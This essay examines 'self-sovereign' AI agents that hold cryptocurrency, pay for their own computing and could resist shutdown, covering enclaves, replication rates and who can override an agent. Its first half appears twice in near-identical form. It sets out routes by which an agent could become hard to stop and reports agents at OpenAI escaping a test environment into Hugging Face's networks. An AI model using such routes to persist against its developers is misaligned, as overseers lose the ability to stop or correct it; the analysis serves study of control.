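# Self-sovereignty in AI agents that hold their own funds, and what it would mean for control

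## How a program can hold money and pay its own bills

A self-sovereign agent, as its builders use the phrase, is an AI agent that holds its own cryptocurrency, signs its own transactions and pays for the computing it runs on. "Agent" here means a language model together with the software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Most agents have a principal, the person or organisation they act for. The principal, often a company or a hobbyist, pays for the model and the server by credit card, and the agent stops running when the payments stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a working definition of a self-sovereign agent as a persistent system that acquires and spends resources to sustain itself "without requiring ongoing human participation", though other writers use the term much more loosely.

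An agent that holds its own funds cannot use a bank account, because banks require a passport or a company registration, which no program has. Card fees are also too high for the small purchases agents make. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Stripe's standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, when a single request to an online service may cost a cent or less. Cryptocurrency removes the identity check and can bring the fee down to a fraction of a cent. Anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can start transacting without approval from a government or a sponsoring institution (Xu, 2026, *The Agent Economy*).

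### Keys and signatures

A blockchain is a public, append-only list of transactions, and many independently run computers keep matching copies of it. The list records funds under an address, which works like an account number. Each address has a matching private key, a secret number used to sign transactions, and whoever can use the key can spend the funds. A wallet is the software or service that stores the key and signs with it.

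Say an agent's wallet signs the message "move one cent from address A to address B". The signature is a number that only A's private key could have produced from that exact message, though anyone can check it without seeing the key. The computers that run the blockchain compute, in effect,

Verify(address A, message, signature) = true or false

and accept the transfer if the result is true and A holds enough money. The function has three inputs, and none of them describes the signer. A person, a ten-line script, a language model and a thief with a copied key all produce the same result. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls the private key a bearer asset for this reason: possession is control, whereas the company that issues an ordinary access key for a web service can limit it or withdraw it. Nor can anyone reverse a transfer once the network has finalised it.

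So a program "holds" money when it can use a key. Whether somebody else can use the same key depends on the custody arrangement. In self-custody, the holder of the funds controls the private key without an intermediary. In provider custody, a company keeps the key and signs when the customer or the customer's agent requests it.

Self-custody is harder for an agent than for a person, because whatever a language model reads or writes ends up in its conversation record. The developer documentation of Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, warns against prompting an agent to generate its own private key, because any system with access to the prompt history could extract the key and empty the wallet. It recommends a wallet service, which lets the agent request transactions without ever seeing the key. This is sensible security advice, but it makes the agent depend on a company for access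 to its money.

A smart contract is a program that a blockchain stores and runs. It has its own address, where it can hold funds and pay them out under its own rules. After deployment, its author can recall it only through powers written into its code. Every computer that validates the blockchain re-runs every contract call, so the network charges a transaction fee, known as gas, to limit computation.

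A stablecoin is a token, usually issued by a company, that aims to match the value of a currency such as the dollar. It gives an agent a steady unit to price things in, which most cryptocurrencies do not. The issuers of the big dollar stablecoins can freeze them.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose an agent needs data that a seller offers at one cent per query. It could pay through x402, a widely used protocol started by the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which has been part of the web's HTTP protocol for decades but was unused for most of that time.

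The agent's software first requests the data. The seller's server replies with code 402 and a machine-readable quote that gives the price, the coin it accepts, the address to pay and a one-time reference number. The reference number stops anyone from using the same approval twice (Philips, 2026, *The x402 protocol and agentic commerce*).

The agent decides whether the data is worth a cent. If it is, the wallet signs an authorisation with the private key, valid only for those terms and for a limited time, and the software sends the original request again with the authorisation attached. No money moves until a facilitator, a payment intermediary between the two sides, verifies the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The stablecoin's contract then checks the signature against the payer's address and moves a cent from the payer's balance to the seller's.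 The server releases the data with a receipt.

Every step in this sequence can run without a person or an AI. A scheduled script and an agent leave identical records, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same obstacle to measuring the market, since nothing on the blockchain marks who controls a payment. The payment network won't reject a payment because a program made it. But for someone judging a claim of self-sovereignty, a long record of transactions from an agent's address is no evidence that the agent decided on any of them, since its developer could have signed every one.

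### Somewhere to run

An agent needs a computer to run on as well as money. A language model cannot run on a blockchain as a smart contract does, because every validating machine would have to repeat each of its calculations. It runs on a server instead, and the operator of an ordinary server can read its memory, copy any private key stored there and switch the server off.

Enclaves are the usual response to the first two of these. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to see into or tamper with. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement that a given piece of code is running inside an enclave, and anyone on another machine can check that statement.

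In rough outline, the developer publishes the agent's code and loads it into an enclave, where the code generates a private key that never leaves the enclave. The attestation ties the agent's address to the published code, so an outsider can confirm that no one kept a copy of the key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) concludes that nobody, including the deployer, can extract the keys or sign in the agent's place. This is true only if the hardware is secure, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that enclaves are not designed to resist someone with physical access to the machine. The outsider also has to read the code, because attestation proves only that a particular program is running, and a program with a back door for its developer would also pass.

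Running a whole language model in an enclave now adds fairly little overhead. Nvidia made its version for H100 graphics processors generally available in June 2024, and Allen and colleagues cite an overhead of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters. In a purely cryptographic alternative, several parties compute jointly on data that none of them can see. Allen and colleagues say this takes about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model of similar size, so for now a private agent in practice has to run in an enclave.

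The agent still has to rent a machine, and a normal cloud company requires an account and a card. On a decentralised computing market, independent owners list hardware at a price, and smart contracts match them with buyers and handle the payment. Xu proposes that agents bid there for processor time from their own wallets. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, claims that an agent can already buy its own inference, meaning runs of the model. It names Venice.ai, which sells inference for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, and Phala, a cloud of enclaves whose attestations a blockchain can check. The models Venice.ai offers are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

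*Agent Inheritance Protocol* calls the resulting loop of earnings against running costs a "digital metabolism". It also says that the principal holds the owner keys, sets the agent's objective and takes the surplus. These owner keys are presumably separate from the signing key sealed in the enclave, so an agent may have an owner even if no one can copy its signing key.

### The payment tools and how much they carry

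Several other payment standards compete with or complement x402. Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from merchants inside a conversation with an assistant. MPP, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, handles payments between machines for services such as inference. In *SoK*, a review of the security of these systems, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged MPP the most mature in operation as of early 2026 and described x402 as an early deployment, not yet a formal standard.

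Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reported at the time that the user can cap what an agent spends in a session and limit the size of each transaction. According to Base's documentation, the user signs in with a one-time code sent by email, Coinbase keeps the private keys in its own infrastructure, and the wallet has x402 built in. The wallet's ready-made skills include sending stablecoins, trading, paying for services and charging for them.

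This wallet is meant for an agent that works for a customer, since whoever owns the email account sets the spending limit. Sponge, another wallet that Base lists, lets software register with a single command and no email account, but the agent still depends on the company behind the wallet. This dependence is easy to miss because the vocabulary is loose. Mao and colleagues, for instance, deliberately use "digital wallet" to cover custodial accounts and delegated payment credentials as well as wallets on a blockchain, so an agent with "its own wallet" may have only a spending allowance.

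Published figures for how much money moves over x402 vary widely by source. The table compares them, including one from the data vendor Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

| Who reports it | Period | Where | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, via PYMNTS | up to February 2026 | not stated | over 50 million | not stated |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
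| Jin and colleagues | 30 days, collected 3 August 2026 | Base | 11.64 million | $639,049 |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | five blockchains | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

The value in the last row is about four thousand times what Jin and colleagues found for a month on Base, and much of the gap comes from how the payments were counted. Bitquery counted every payment with the technical form of an x402 payment, and reports that almost all of the value went through one bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. The other researchers counted only payments relayed by known x402 facilitators. When Ling and colleagues excluded payments on Base that did not come from a listed facilitator, they removed under 3% of the payments but about 94% of the value.

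Even the narrower counts are weak evidence of what agents do. Ling and colleagues grouped addresses by signs of a common source, such as who had first funded them, and then checked whether each payment left its group. About 21% of the payments were circular, either from a wallet to itself or within a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a linked group, which could be an operator inflating the numbers or a custodial platform moving money between its own accounts. Inflating the numbers costs an operator almost nothing because the facilitators pay the fees, and about $355,583 would have covered the fees for all 136.7 million payments. Ling and colleagues estimated that at most $20.3 million of the trade was truly independent, and they could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name.

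Hodge tried to isolate agents' payments directly. After removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained, of which 0.6% to 7.5% looked like the work of agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The tests classify an address that repeatedly pays the same price as a script, so they may miss agents that do a single job, as Hodge concedes. I would not rely on either end of the range, but agents that pay their own bills with no customer behind them can account for only part of this already small total.

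## How a program can hold money and pay its own bills

A self-sovereign agent, as its builders use the phrase, is an AI agent that holds its own cryptocurrency, signs its own transactions and pays for the computing it runs on. "Agent" here means a language model together with the software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Most agents have a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. The principal, such as a company or a hobbyist, pays for the model and the server by credit card, and the agent stops running if the payments stop. The working definition of a self-sovereign agent in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) is a persistent system that acquires and spends resources to sustain itself "without requiring ongoing human participation". Other writers also call much less independent agents self-sovereign.

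An agent that holds its own funds can't rely on a bank account, because banks require a passport or a company registration, which no program has. Card fees are also too high for the things agents buy. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, cite Stripe's standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, when a single request to an online service may cost a cent or less. Cryptocurrency removes the identity check and can bring the fee down to a fraction of a cent. As Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy*, anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can start transacting without approval from a government or a sponsoring institution.

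### Keys and signatures

A blockchain is a public, append-only list of transactions, and many independently run computers keep matching copies of it. The list records funds under addresses, which work like account numbers. Each address has a matching private key, a secret number used to sign transactions, and whoever can use the key can spend the funds. A wallet is the software or service that stores the key and signs transactions with it.

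Say an agent's wallet signs the message "move one cent from address A to address B". The signature is a number that only A's private key could have produced from that exact message, though anyone can check it without seeing the key. The computers that run the blockchain compute, in effect,

Verify(address A, message, signature) = true or false

and accept the transfer if the result is true and A holds enough money. The function has three inputs, and none of them describes the signer. A person, a ten-line script, a language model and a thief with a copied key all produce the same result. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls the private key a bearer asset for this reason: possession is control, whereas the company that issues an ordinary access key for a web service can limit it or withdraw it. Nor can anyone reverse a transfer once the network has finalised it.

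A program "holds" money when it can use a key. Custody concerns whether somebody else can use the same key. In self-custody, the holder of the funds controls the private key without an intermediary. In custody by a provider, a company keeps the key and signs when the customer or the customer's agent requests it.

Self-custody is harder for an agent than for a person, because whatever a language model reads or writes ends up in its conversation record. The developer documentation of Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, warns against prompting an agent to generate its own private key, because any system with access to the prompt history could extract the key, and a thief could then empty the wallet. It recommends a wallet service, so that the agent requests transactions and never sees the key. This is sensible security advice, but it means the agent depends on a company to access its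 money.

A smart contract is a program that a blockchain stores and runs. It has its own address and can hold funds and pay them out under its own rules. After deploying it, the author can recall it only through powers written into its code. Every computer that validates the blockchain has to re-run every contract call, so the network charges a fee, called gas, to limit computation.

A stablecoin is a token, usually issued by a company, that aims to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Unlike most cryptocurrencies, it gives an agent a steady unit to price things in. The issuers of the largest dollar stablecoins can also freeze them.

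### One payment from start to finish

Suppose an agent needs some data that a seller offers at one cent per query. The agent can pay through x402, a widely used protocol started by the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", a part of the web's HTTP protocol that went largely unused for most of its history.

The agent's software first requests the data. The seller's server replies with code 402 and a machine-readable quote listing the price, the coin it accepts, the address to pay and a one-time reference number. The reference number stops anyone from using the same approval twice (Philips, 2026, *The x402 protocol and agentic commerce*).

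The agent then decides whether the data is worth a cent. If it is, the wallet uses the private key to sign an authorisation that is valid only for those terms and for a limited time, and the software resends the original request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet. A payment intermediary, called a facilitator, verifies the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The stablecoin's contract checks the signature against the payer's address and transfers a cent from the payer's balance to the recipient's. The server then releases the data with a receipt.

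No step in this sequence requires a person or an AI, and programs can use the payment network freely. A scheduled script and an agent leave identical records, according to Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, had the same problem when they tried to measure the market, because nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment. Someone judging a claim of self-sovereignty therefore can't treat a long record of transactions from an agent's address as evidence that the agent decided on any of them, since its developer could have signed every one.

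### Somewhere to run

An agent that holds money also needs a computer to run on. A language model cannot run on a blockchain the way a smart contract does, because every validating machine would have to repeat all of the model's calculations. It runs on a server instead, and the operator of an ordinary server can read its memory, copy any private key stored there and switch the machine off.

The usual way to prevent the snooping and the copying is to run the program in an enclave, or trusted execution environment. This is a hardware-protected area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to see into or tamper with. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement that specific code is running inside an enclave, and anyone on another machine can check that statement.

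In outline, the developer publishes the agent's code and loads it into an enclave, where the code generates a private key that never leaves. The attestation ties the agent's address to the published code, so an outsider can confirm that no one kept a copy of the key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) concludes that nobody, including the deployer, can extract the keys or sign in the agent's place. That is true only if the hardware is secure, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that enclaves are not proof against someone with physical access to the machine. The outsider also has to read the code, because attestation proves only that a particular program is running, and a program with a back door for its developer would also pass.

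Running a whole language model in this way now adds fairly little overhead. Nvidia's version for its H100 graphics processors became generally available in June 2024, and Allen and colleagues cite an overhead of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters. They put a purely cryptographic alternative, in which several parties compute jointly without showing one another their data, at about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model of similar size. For now, an agent that keeps secrets from its host therefore has to run in an enclave in practice.

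The agent still has to rent a machine, and a normal cloud company requires an account and a card. On a decentralised computing market, independent owners list hardware at a price, and smart contracts match them with buyers and handle the payment. Xu proposes that agents use their own wallets to bid for processor time on these markets. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, claims that an agent can already buy its own inference, meaning runs of the model. It names Venice.ai, which sells inference for cryptocurrency without accounts, and Phala, a cloud of enclaves whose attestations a blockchain can check. The Venice.ai models it describes are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

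*Agent Inheritance Protocol* calls an agent's cycle of earning money and paying its running costs a "digital metabolism". It also says that the principal holds the owner keys, sets the agent's objective and takes the surplus. These owner keys are presumably separate from the signing key inside the enclave, so an agent may have an owner even if no one can copy its signing key.

### The payment tools and how much they carry

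Several other payment standards compete with x402 or complement it. Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from merchants inside a conversation with an assistant. MPP, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, handles payments between machines for services such as inference. In *SoK*, a review of the security of such systems, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged MPP the most mature in operation as of early 2026 and described x402 as an early deployment that was not yet a formal standard.

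Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reported at the launch that the user can cap an agent's spending per session and per transaction. According to Base's documentation, the user signs in with an emailed one-time code, Coinbase keeps the private keys in its own infrastructure, and the wallet has x402 built in. The wallet's ready-made skills include sending stablecoins, trading, paying for services and charging for them.

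This wallet is designed for an agent that works for a customer, and whoever owns the email account sets the spending limit. Sponge, another wallet in the same documentation, lets software register with a single command and no email, but there is still a company behind the wallet. The term "wallet" is also used loosely. Mao and colleagues, for instance, deliberately use "digital wallet" to cover custodial accounts and delegated payment credentials as well as wallets on a blockchain, so an agent with "its own wallet" may have only a spending allowance.

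Published counts of how much money moves over x402 vary widely by source. The table lists them, including one from the data vendor Bitquery, *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

| Who reports it | Period | Where | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, via PYMNTS | up to February 2026 | not stated | over 50 million | not stated |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
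| Jin and colleagues | 30 days, collected 3 August 2026 | Base | 11.64 million | $639,049 |
| Hodge | since May 2025, published 9 September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | five blockchains | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

The value Bitquery counted is about four thousand times what Jin and colleagues found for a month on Base, probably mostly because their methods differed. Bitquery counted every payment with the technical shape of an x402 payment, and reports that almost all of the value went through one bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. The academic teams and Hodge counted only payments that went through known x402 facilitators. When Ling and colleagues dropped the payments on Base that no listed facilitator had relayed, they lost under 3% of the payments but about 94% of the value.

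Even the narrower counts are poor evidence about agents. Ling and colleagues grouped addresses by signs of a common source, such as who had first funded them, and checked whether each payment left its group. About 21% of the payments were circular, either from a wallet to itself or within a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a linked group, which could be an operator inflating the numbers or a custodial platform moving money between its own accounts. Inflating the numbers costs an operator almost nothing, because the facilitators pay the fees, which came to only about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments. Ling and colleagues estimated independent trade at no more than $20.3 million, and could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name.

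Hodge tried to isolate the agents' payments directly. He removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025, looked like the work of agents. The tests classify an address that repeatedly pays the same price as a script, so Hodge concedes that they may miss agents that do a single job. Agents that pay their own bills, with no customer behind them, can account for only part of this small total.

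### Where the idea came from

Most of the parts are older than the agents. The web's designers created code 402 because they imagined browsers that would pay for pages. Allen and colleagues argue that the idea failed because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents, a problem that cheaper payment through cryptocurrency did not solve. Software can make that decision instantly under a policy its user sets once. Mao and colleagues point out that researchers had also devised delegated payment schemes for software agents long before language models could run them. Bitcoin's founding paper then showed in 2008 how to transfer value without a bank, and Ethereum added smart contracts.

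The term "self-sovereign" comes from digital identity, where it describes an identifier that its holder creates and controls without needing an authority to issue it. Xu applies it to software in nearly the same sense, describing an agent that generates its own identifier at startup, under a World Wide Web Consortium standard, and can begin trading at once. *Self-Sovereign Agent* applies the term to the whole running system, which has to cover its costs, survive the loss of any one host and adapt. This is a much bigger claim, because any program can create an identifier in a fraction of a second, and doing so implies very little else about the program.

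An agent with its own wallet is not necessarily self-sovereign, because someone may still be able to shut it down. Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for one that nobody can shut down, and treat a cryptocurrency wallet as something such an agent may also have. When builders call an agent self-sovereign, their claim therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the agent pays its own bills and no one else can take its money or stop it. The second is what that would change, if true, for the people who may need to control it.

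## Settling what "self-sovereign" is being used to claim

A builder who calls an agent self-sovereign may mean that other people ought to leave it alone, that it chooses its own goals, that it works without supervision, that nobody can switch it off, or that it meets a published definition with several parts. Evidence for one of these claims is often irrelevant to another. For example, proof that an agent's key sits in a sealed enclave helps establish who can spend its money, but not whether it chose its goals. So it helps to identify which claim a builder is making, and what would satisfy it, before checking the facts about a particular agent.

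### A right to be left alone

Sovereignty is a moral idea when applied to an individual. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), a study of AI agents on decentralised infrastructure, quotes the line and describes it as a boundary against outside interference. Mill allowed interference only to prevent harm to others. Later claims to privacy and to control over personal data draw on the same tradition.

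A right of this kind limits what others may do, regardless of what they are able to do. Prisoners have it even though guards can do almost anything to them, while being hard to break into doesn't give a bank vault any such right. The test for an agent is therefore whether switching it off would wrong the agent itself, rather than its owner or customers. Facts about keys, enclaves or earnings can't settle that, so a builder who makes this claim has to argue that the agent has interests that count morally. *Self-Sovereign Agent* makes no such argument. It assumes that language models lack self-consciousness, because there is no conclusive evidence that they have it, and treats them as systems that follow instructions.

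A stronger version of the moral claim is that people own themselves in much the way they own things, and so own what they earn by their work. Extending this to an agent's earnings, as its builder may be tempted to do, assumes that an agent can own things at all. And even someone who owns himself doesn't thereby own the materials he works with. A carpenter who makes a table from another person's wood has at most a claim to wages. Most of what goes into an agent's earnings also comes from others, typically a model trained by one company, hardware owned by another, and starting money from its deployer.

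### Choosing its own goals

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for giving oneself a law. In that sense, an agent governs itself only if it sets its own ends, or can at least examine the ends others gave it and accept or reject them. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) cites scholars who consider the word inseparable from its origins in Enlightenment ideas of individual liberty and moral judgement. Computer scientists adopted the word but required much less of an agent. Among the 1990s definitions the paper collects, Franklin and Graesser's requires an agent to pursue "its own agenda", but Russell and Norvig's requires only that it operate successfully in a wide variety of environments, given time to adapt. A system that pursues somebody else's goal could meet Russell and Norvig's definition.

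The test for self-government is whether the agent can reconsider and drop its top-level goal. What the agent writes about the goal is weak evidence, because a language model can fluently endorse almost any goal in its instructions, and the endorsement may not affect what it does next. It would be stronger evidence if an agent, unprompted, rejected its goal and then stopped pursuing it. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) doubts that AI can qualify as an agent at all on what she calls the volitional view of agency. When a system's behaviour is ethically significant, she would have people treat the system as the outcome of political processes and not as an agent.

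The agents in *Self-Sovereign Agent* fail this test by design. The paper covers only agents that have a top-level goal fixed by their developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and do not rewrite it. This restriction is meant to keep the risk analysis manageable, not to recommend a design to builders. Still, it seems odd to say that an agent governs itself if its developer chose its goal.

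The best reply is that where a goal comes from matters less than how much it leaves the agent to decide. Evolution and upbringing gave people their basic drives, yet hardly anyone concludes that people don't govern themselves. An agent told only to keep earning still has to decide what to sell, which customers to take and when to abandon a line of work. This shows that an agent can govern itself while pursuing a goal it was given. But the agents in the paper still don't qualify as self-governing, because they can choose how to earn money but can't decide, as a person can, that money is a poor thing to live for and change course.

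A fixed goal also offers less control than it seems to. According to the paper, a fully self-sovereign agent would keep running even if its developer later wanted to stop it. It would then be following the instruction the developer gave at launch over the developer's current wishes.

### What a wallet adds

In their survey, Allen and colleagues list misconceptions about AI and cryptocurrency, including the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. They trace part of the confusion to the word "autonomous", which has different meanings in two fields. AI researchers use it for a system that acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of only following fixed rules, which Allen and colleagues call intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers use it for a smart contract that resists tampering, censorship and shutdown,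 which they call execution autonomy. A simple smart contract can have a great deal of execution autonomy and no intelligence autonomy. The reverse is usually true of AI agents, because whoever administers the server can turn them off.

On this argument, a wallet adds only automation, which lets the agent pay and trade without a person approving each transaction. It doesn't add intelligence autonomy, because the model gets no better at deciding what to do, or execution autonomy, because an administrator can still switch off the server. Even the automation doesn't require a blockchain, since software can also move money through centralised financial systems. Allen and colleagues concede that a blockchain payment system can be hard to censor, but an agent doesn't become hard to censor by using one.

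The argument is sound for a wallet alone, but it leaves out what an agent might buy. An agent that can rent a second server before someone shuts down the first is harder to stop, and doing so requires money that no sponsor controls. *Self-Sovereign Agent* calls wallets "a necessary primitive" for staying autonomous across organisations and jurisdictions. Both positions can be right, since a wallet may be necessary for that independence but far from sufficient.

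To test for intelligence autonomy, an evaluator can put the agent in a situation its developer didn't foresee and see whether it finds a workable course. To test for execution autonomy, the evaluator can ask the server's operator, and then the model's supplier, to try to stop the program. Readers can't predict either result from the word "autonomous" in a product description. Mao and colleagues define an autonomous financial agent partly as one that plans its own transactions and doesn't need human approval for each one. They exclude trading bots that follow fixed rules, so the term covers automation with some intelligence autonomy, including agents that their owners can halt with one click.

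### Nobody who can stop it alone

Execution autonomy is close to what Hu and Rong mean by sovereignty. They start by asking who can intervene decisively when a system has to stop, change or end, and they call an agent sovereign, in a narrow sense, to the extent that nobody can do so alone. They call this negative sovereignty because the agent can resist termination but gains no power to terminate anyone else. The term could mislead readers from international relations, where Robert Jackson, whom Hu and Rong mention, used it for the recognition a state receives from other states, however little it can actually do, whereas Hu and Rong's sense doesn't involve recognition.

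The word "alone" matters because an agent may have negative sovereignty and still be stopped by several parties acting together. A supermajority of the computers that validate a blockchain could halt a contract that none of them could halt individually. Hu and Rong suggest this kind of collective action as a possible way to govern sovereign agents.

The resistance comes from the systems underneath the agent, and Hu and Rong call it infrastructural sovereignty. They contrast it with the institutional sovereignty of a state, which depends on laws, constitutions and recognition. They count six layers: cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, the decentralised computing market, the enclave, and the agent's own software, memory and keys. Infrastructural hardness is how strongly these layers resist override by one party. Factors that raise it include many independent machines,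 exclusive control of the private key, rules that only a broad consensus can change, and enough money to outlast the loss of any one provider. The agent's intelligence is not on their list. A sophisticated agent on an ordinary cloud server has low hardness, while a program that follows a few rigid rules on a major blockchain may have high hardness.

Hu and Rong describe hardness as the combined effect of all the layers. How hard an agent is to stop, though, depends on the softest layer it can't do without. If an agent has a key that nobody can copy but runs on only one host, one phone call to the host may be enough to stop it. Hu and Rong also point out that hardness varies by domain, because an agent might hold its funds securely while a social media company could still suspend its account. An evaluator therefore needs to list, for each way of overriding the agent (stopping it, changing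 it, taking its funds), everyone who could do so without help. The agent is sovereign only with respect to the kinds of override for which nobody is listed.

### Control without authority

An empty list can sound like a kind of rank, since "sovereign" is a word for monarchs and states. The word also tends to merge authority and control, which the political scientist Stephen Krasner separates. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) observes that people who say globalisation erodes sovereignty mean that states have trouble controlling what crosses their borders. They don't dispute the states' authority to manage those borders. Krasner calls sovereignty a "basket of goods" that don't necessarily go together. Zaire in the 1990s, for example, kept its international recognition while its government had little effective control of the country.

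Hu and Rong quote his definition of authority as a mutually recognised right to engage in particular activities. Control needs no such right, because an actor can exercise it by force or by technical means. Negative sovereignty means only that other people lack control over the agent. They can still have the right to stop it, and needn't owe it obedience. A computer worm, for example, may spread faster than administrators can remove it, so no single administrator can end it. Each is still entitled to try, and deleting a copy doesn't wrong the worm. Hu and Rong accept this, and say they don't use their term to claim legitimate authority.

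Krasner argues that a long loss of control can weaken a claim to authority. A court, for example, might lose standing if agents regularly defeated its orders, but the agents would gain no authority from its loss.

### Whether borrowed independence counts

If the hardness belongs to the infrastructure, the "self" in "self-sovereign" looks doubtful. Hu and Rong themselves call an agent's sovereignty derivative and relational, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes it as "a property of the substrate". The same program, with the same goal and memory, would lose its sovereignty on an ordinary cloud server, so it is hard to see how the independence was ever the program's own.

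The best reply is that all independence has outside supports. A state's sovereignty depends on recognition and working institutions, and a person's independence depends on an income and police protection, but neither is considered fake just because those supports could fail. The reply works best for an agent that finds and pays for its own infrastructure and leaves a host that threatens it, because its own actions help keep it running. It works badly for an agent that a developer placed in an enclave and that cannot move, because the developer alone made it hard to stop.

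These agents' independence depends on the infrastructure they run on, which matters for control. Hu and Rong point out that a measure that cannot reach the infrastructure won't reach the agent, but a change to the infrastructure may affect every agent that runs on it.

### A definition with four properties

*Self-Sovereign Agent* breaks the claim into four properties, and an agent needs all of them:

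- Operational independence: it can perform tasks, run programs and use services without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it can acquire, manage and spend enough to keep itself going, without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that any single actor would find it hard to shut down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as conditions change.

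Despite its name, operational independence amounts to little more than automation. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes it as an agent's ability to decide what it wants to do. That small slip turns a technical claim into a much larger one about self-government, which the agents in the paper lack.

The paper also arranges the properties into four levels, from an ordinary tool to a fully self-sovereign agent.

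| Level | What the agent can do | How others can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Use tools over many steps, with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control its own funds and cover its running costs | Shut down its host, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Set up new copies elsewhere and pass its keys and memory to them | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
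| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and deploy changes to its own code, tools and strategy | No single organisation has the means |

Each level requires the ones below it, so a coding agent that rewrites its own tools but runs on a customer's credit card is still at Level 1. According to the paper, which appeared in April 2026, no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet.

The condition for Level 3 is an inequality:

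λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new working copies come online, and the right side is the rate at which others take copies down. Even when the left side is larger, a small group of copies can die out through bad luck. Suppose both rates apply to each copy, and copies appear and disappear independently. In the standard model, a group of n copies eventually dies out with probability (λ_takedown / λ_spawn)ⁿ. If each copy produces three new ones a month on average and the takedown rate is two per copy per month, a group that starts with one copy has a two-in-three chance of dying out, and a group that starts with ten has about a 2% chance.

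Copies are also rarely independent. If they all call the same model provider, that provider can stop them all at once, however fast they multiply. Copies can also depend on the same funds. The paper describes designs in which each copy keeps its own wallet, all copies draw on one wallet that the developer set up, or each copy keeps working funds and pays part of its surplus to the developer. It predicts that the designs that pay the developer will come first. With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the money and leave every copy without funds, so an agent can spread widely and still lack resource autonomy.

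Persistence and infrastructural hardness make an agent hard to stop in different ways. A Level 3 agent can run on ordinary servers, where each operator could delete the copy it hosts, and survive because it has many copies. An agent on hard infrastructure may have only one copy. An evaluator can test persistence by shutting down the host under controlled conditions and seeing whether the agent reappears elsewhere without help. Cutting off the sponsor's money tests resource autonomy, and changing a price or a platform's rules tests adaptive capability.

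### Sovereign and rogue

Ball uses a real case to distinguish sovereign agents from rogue ones, which are easy to confuse. Agents under test at OpenAI exploited weaknesses in the company's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and got into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face. They were rogue because no human knew of this or had approved it. But they were not sovereign, because somebody could still have unplugged the hardware they ran on. Their weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's machines, and the agents made no attempt to copy them or to find computing elsewhere.

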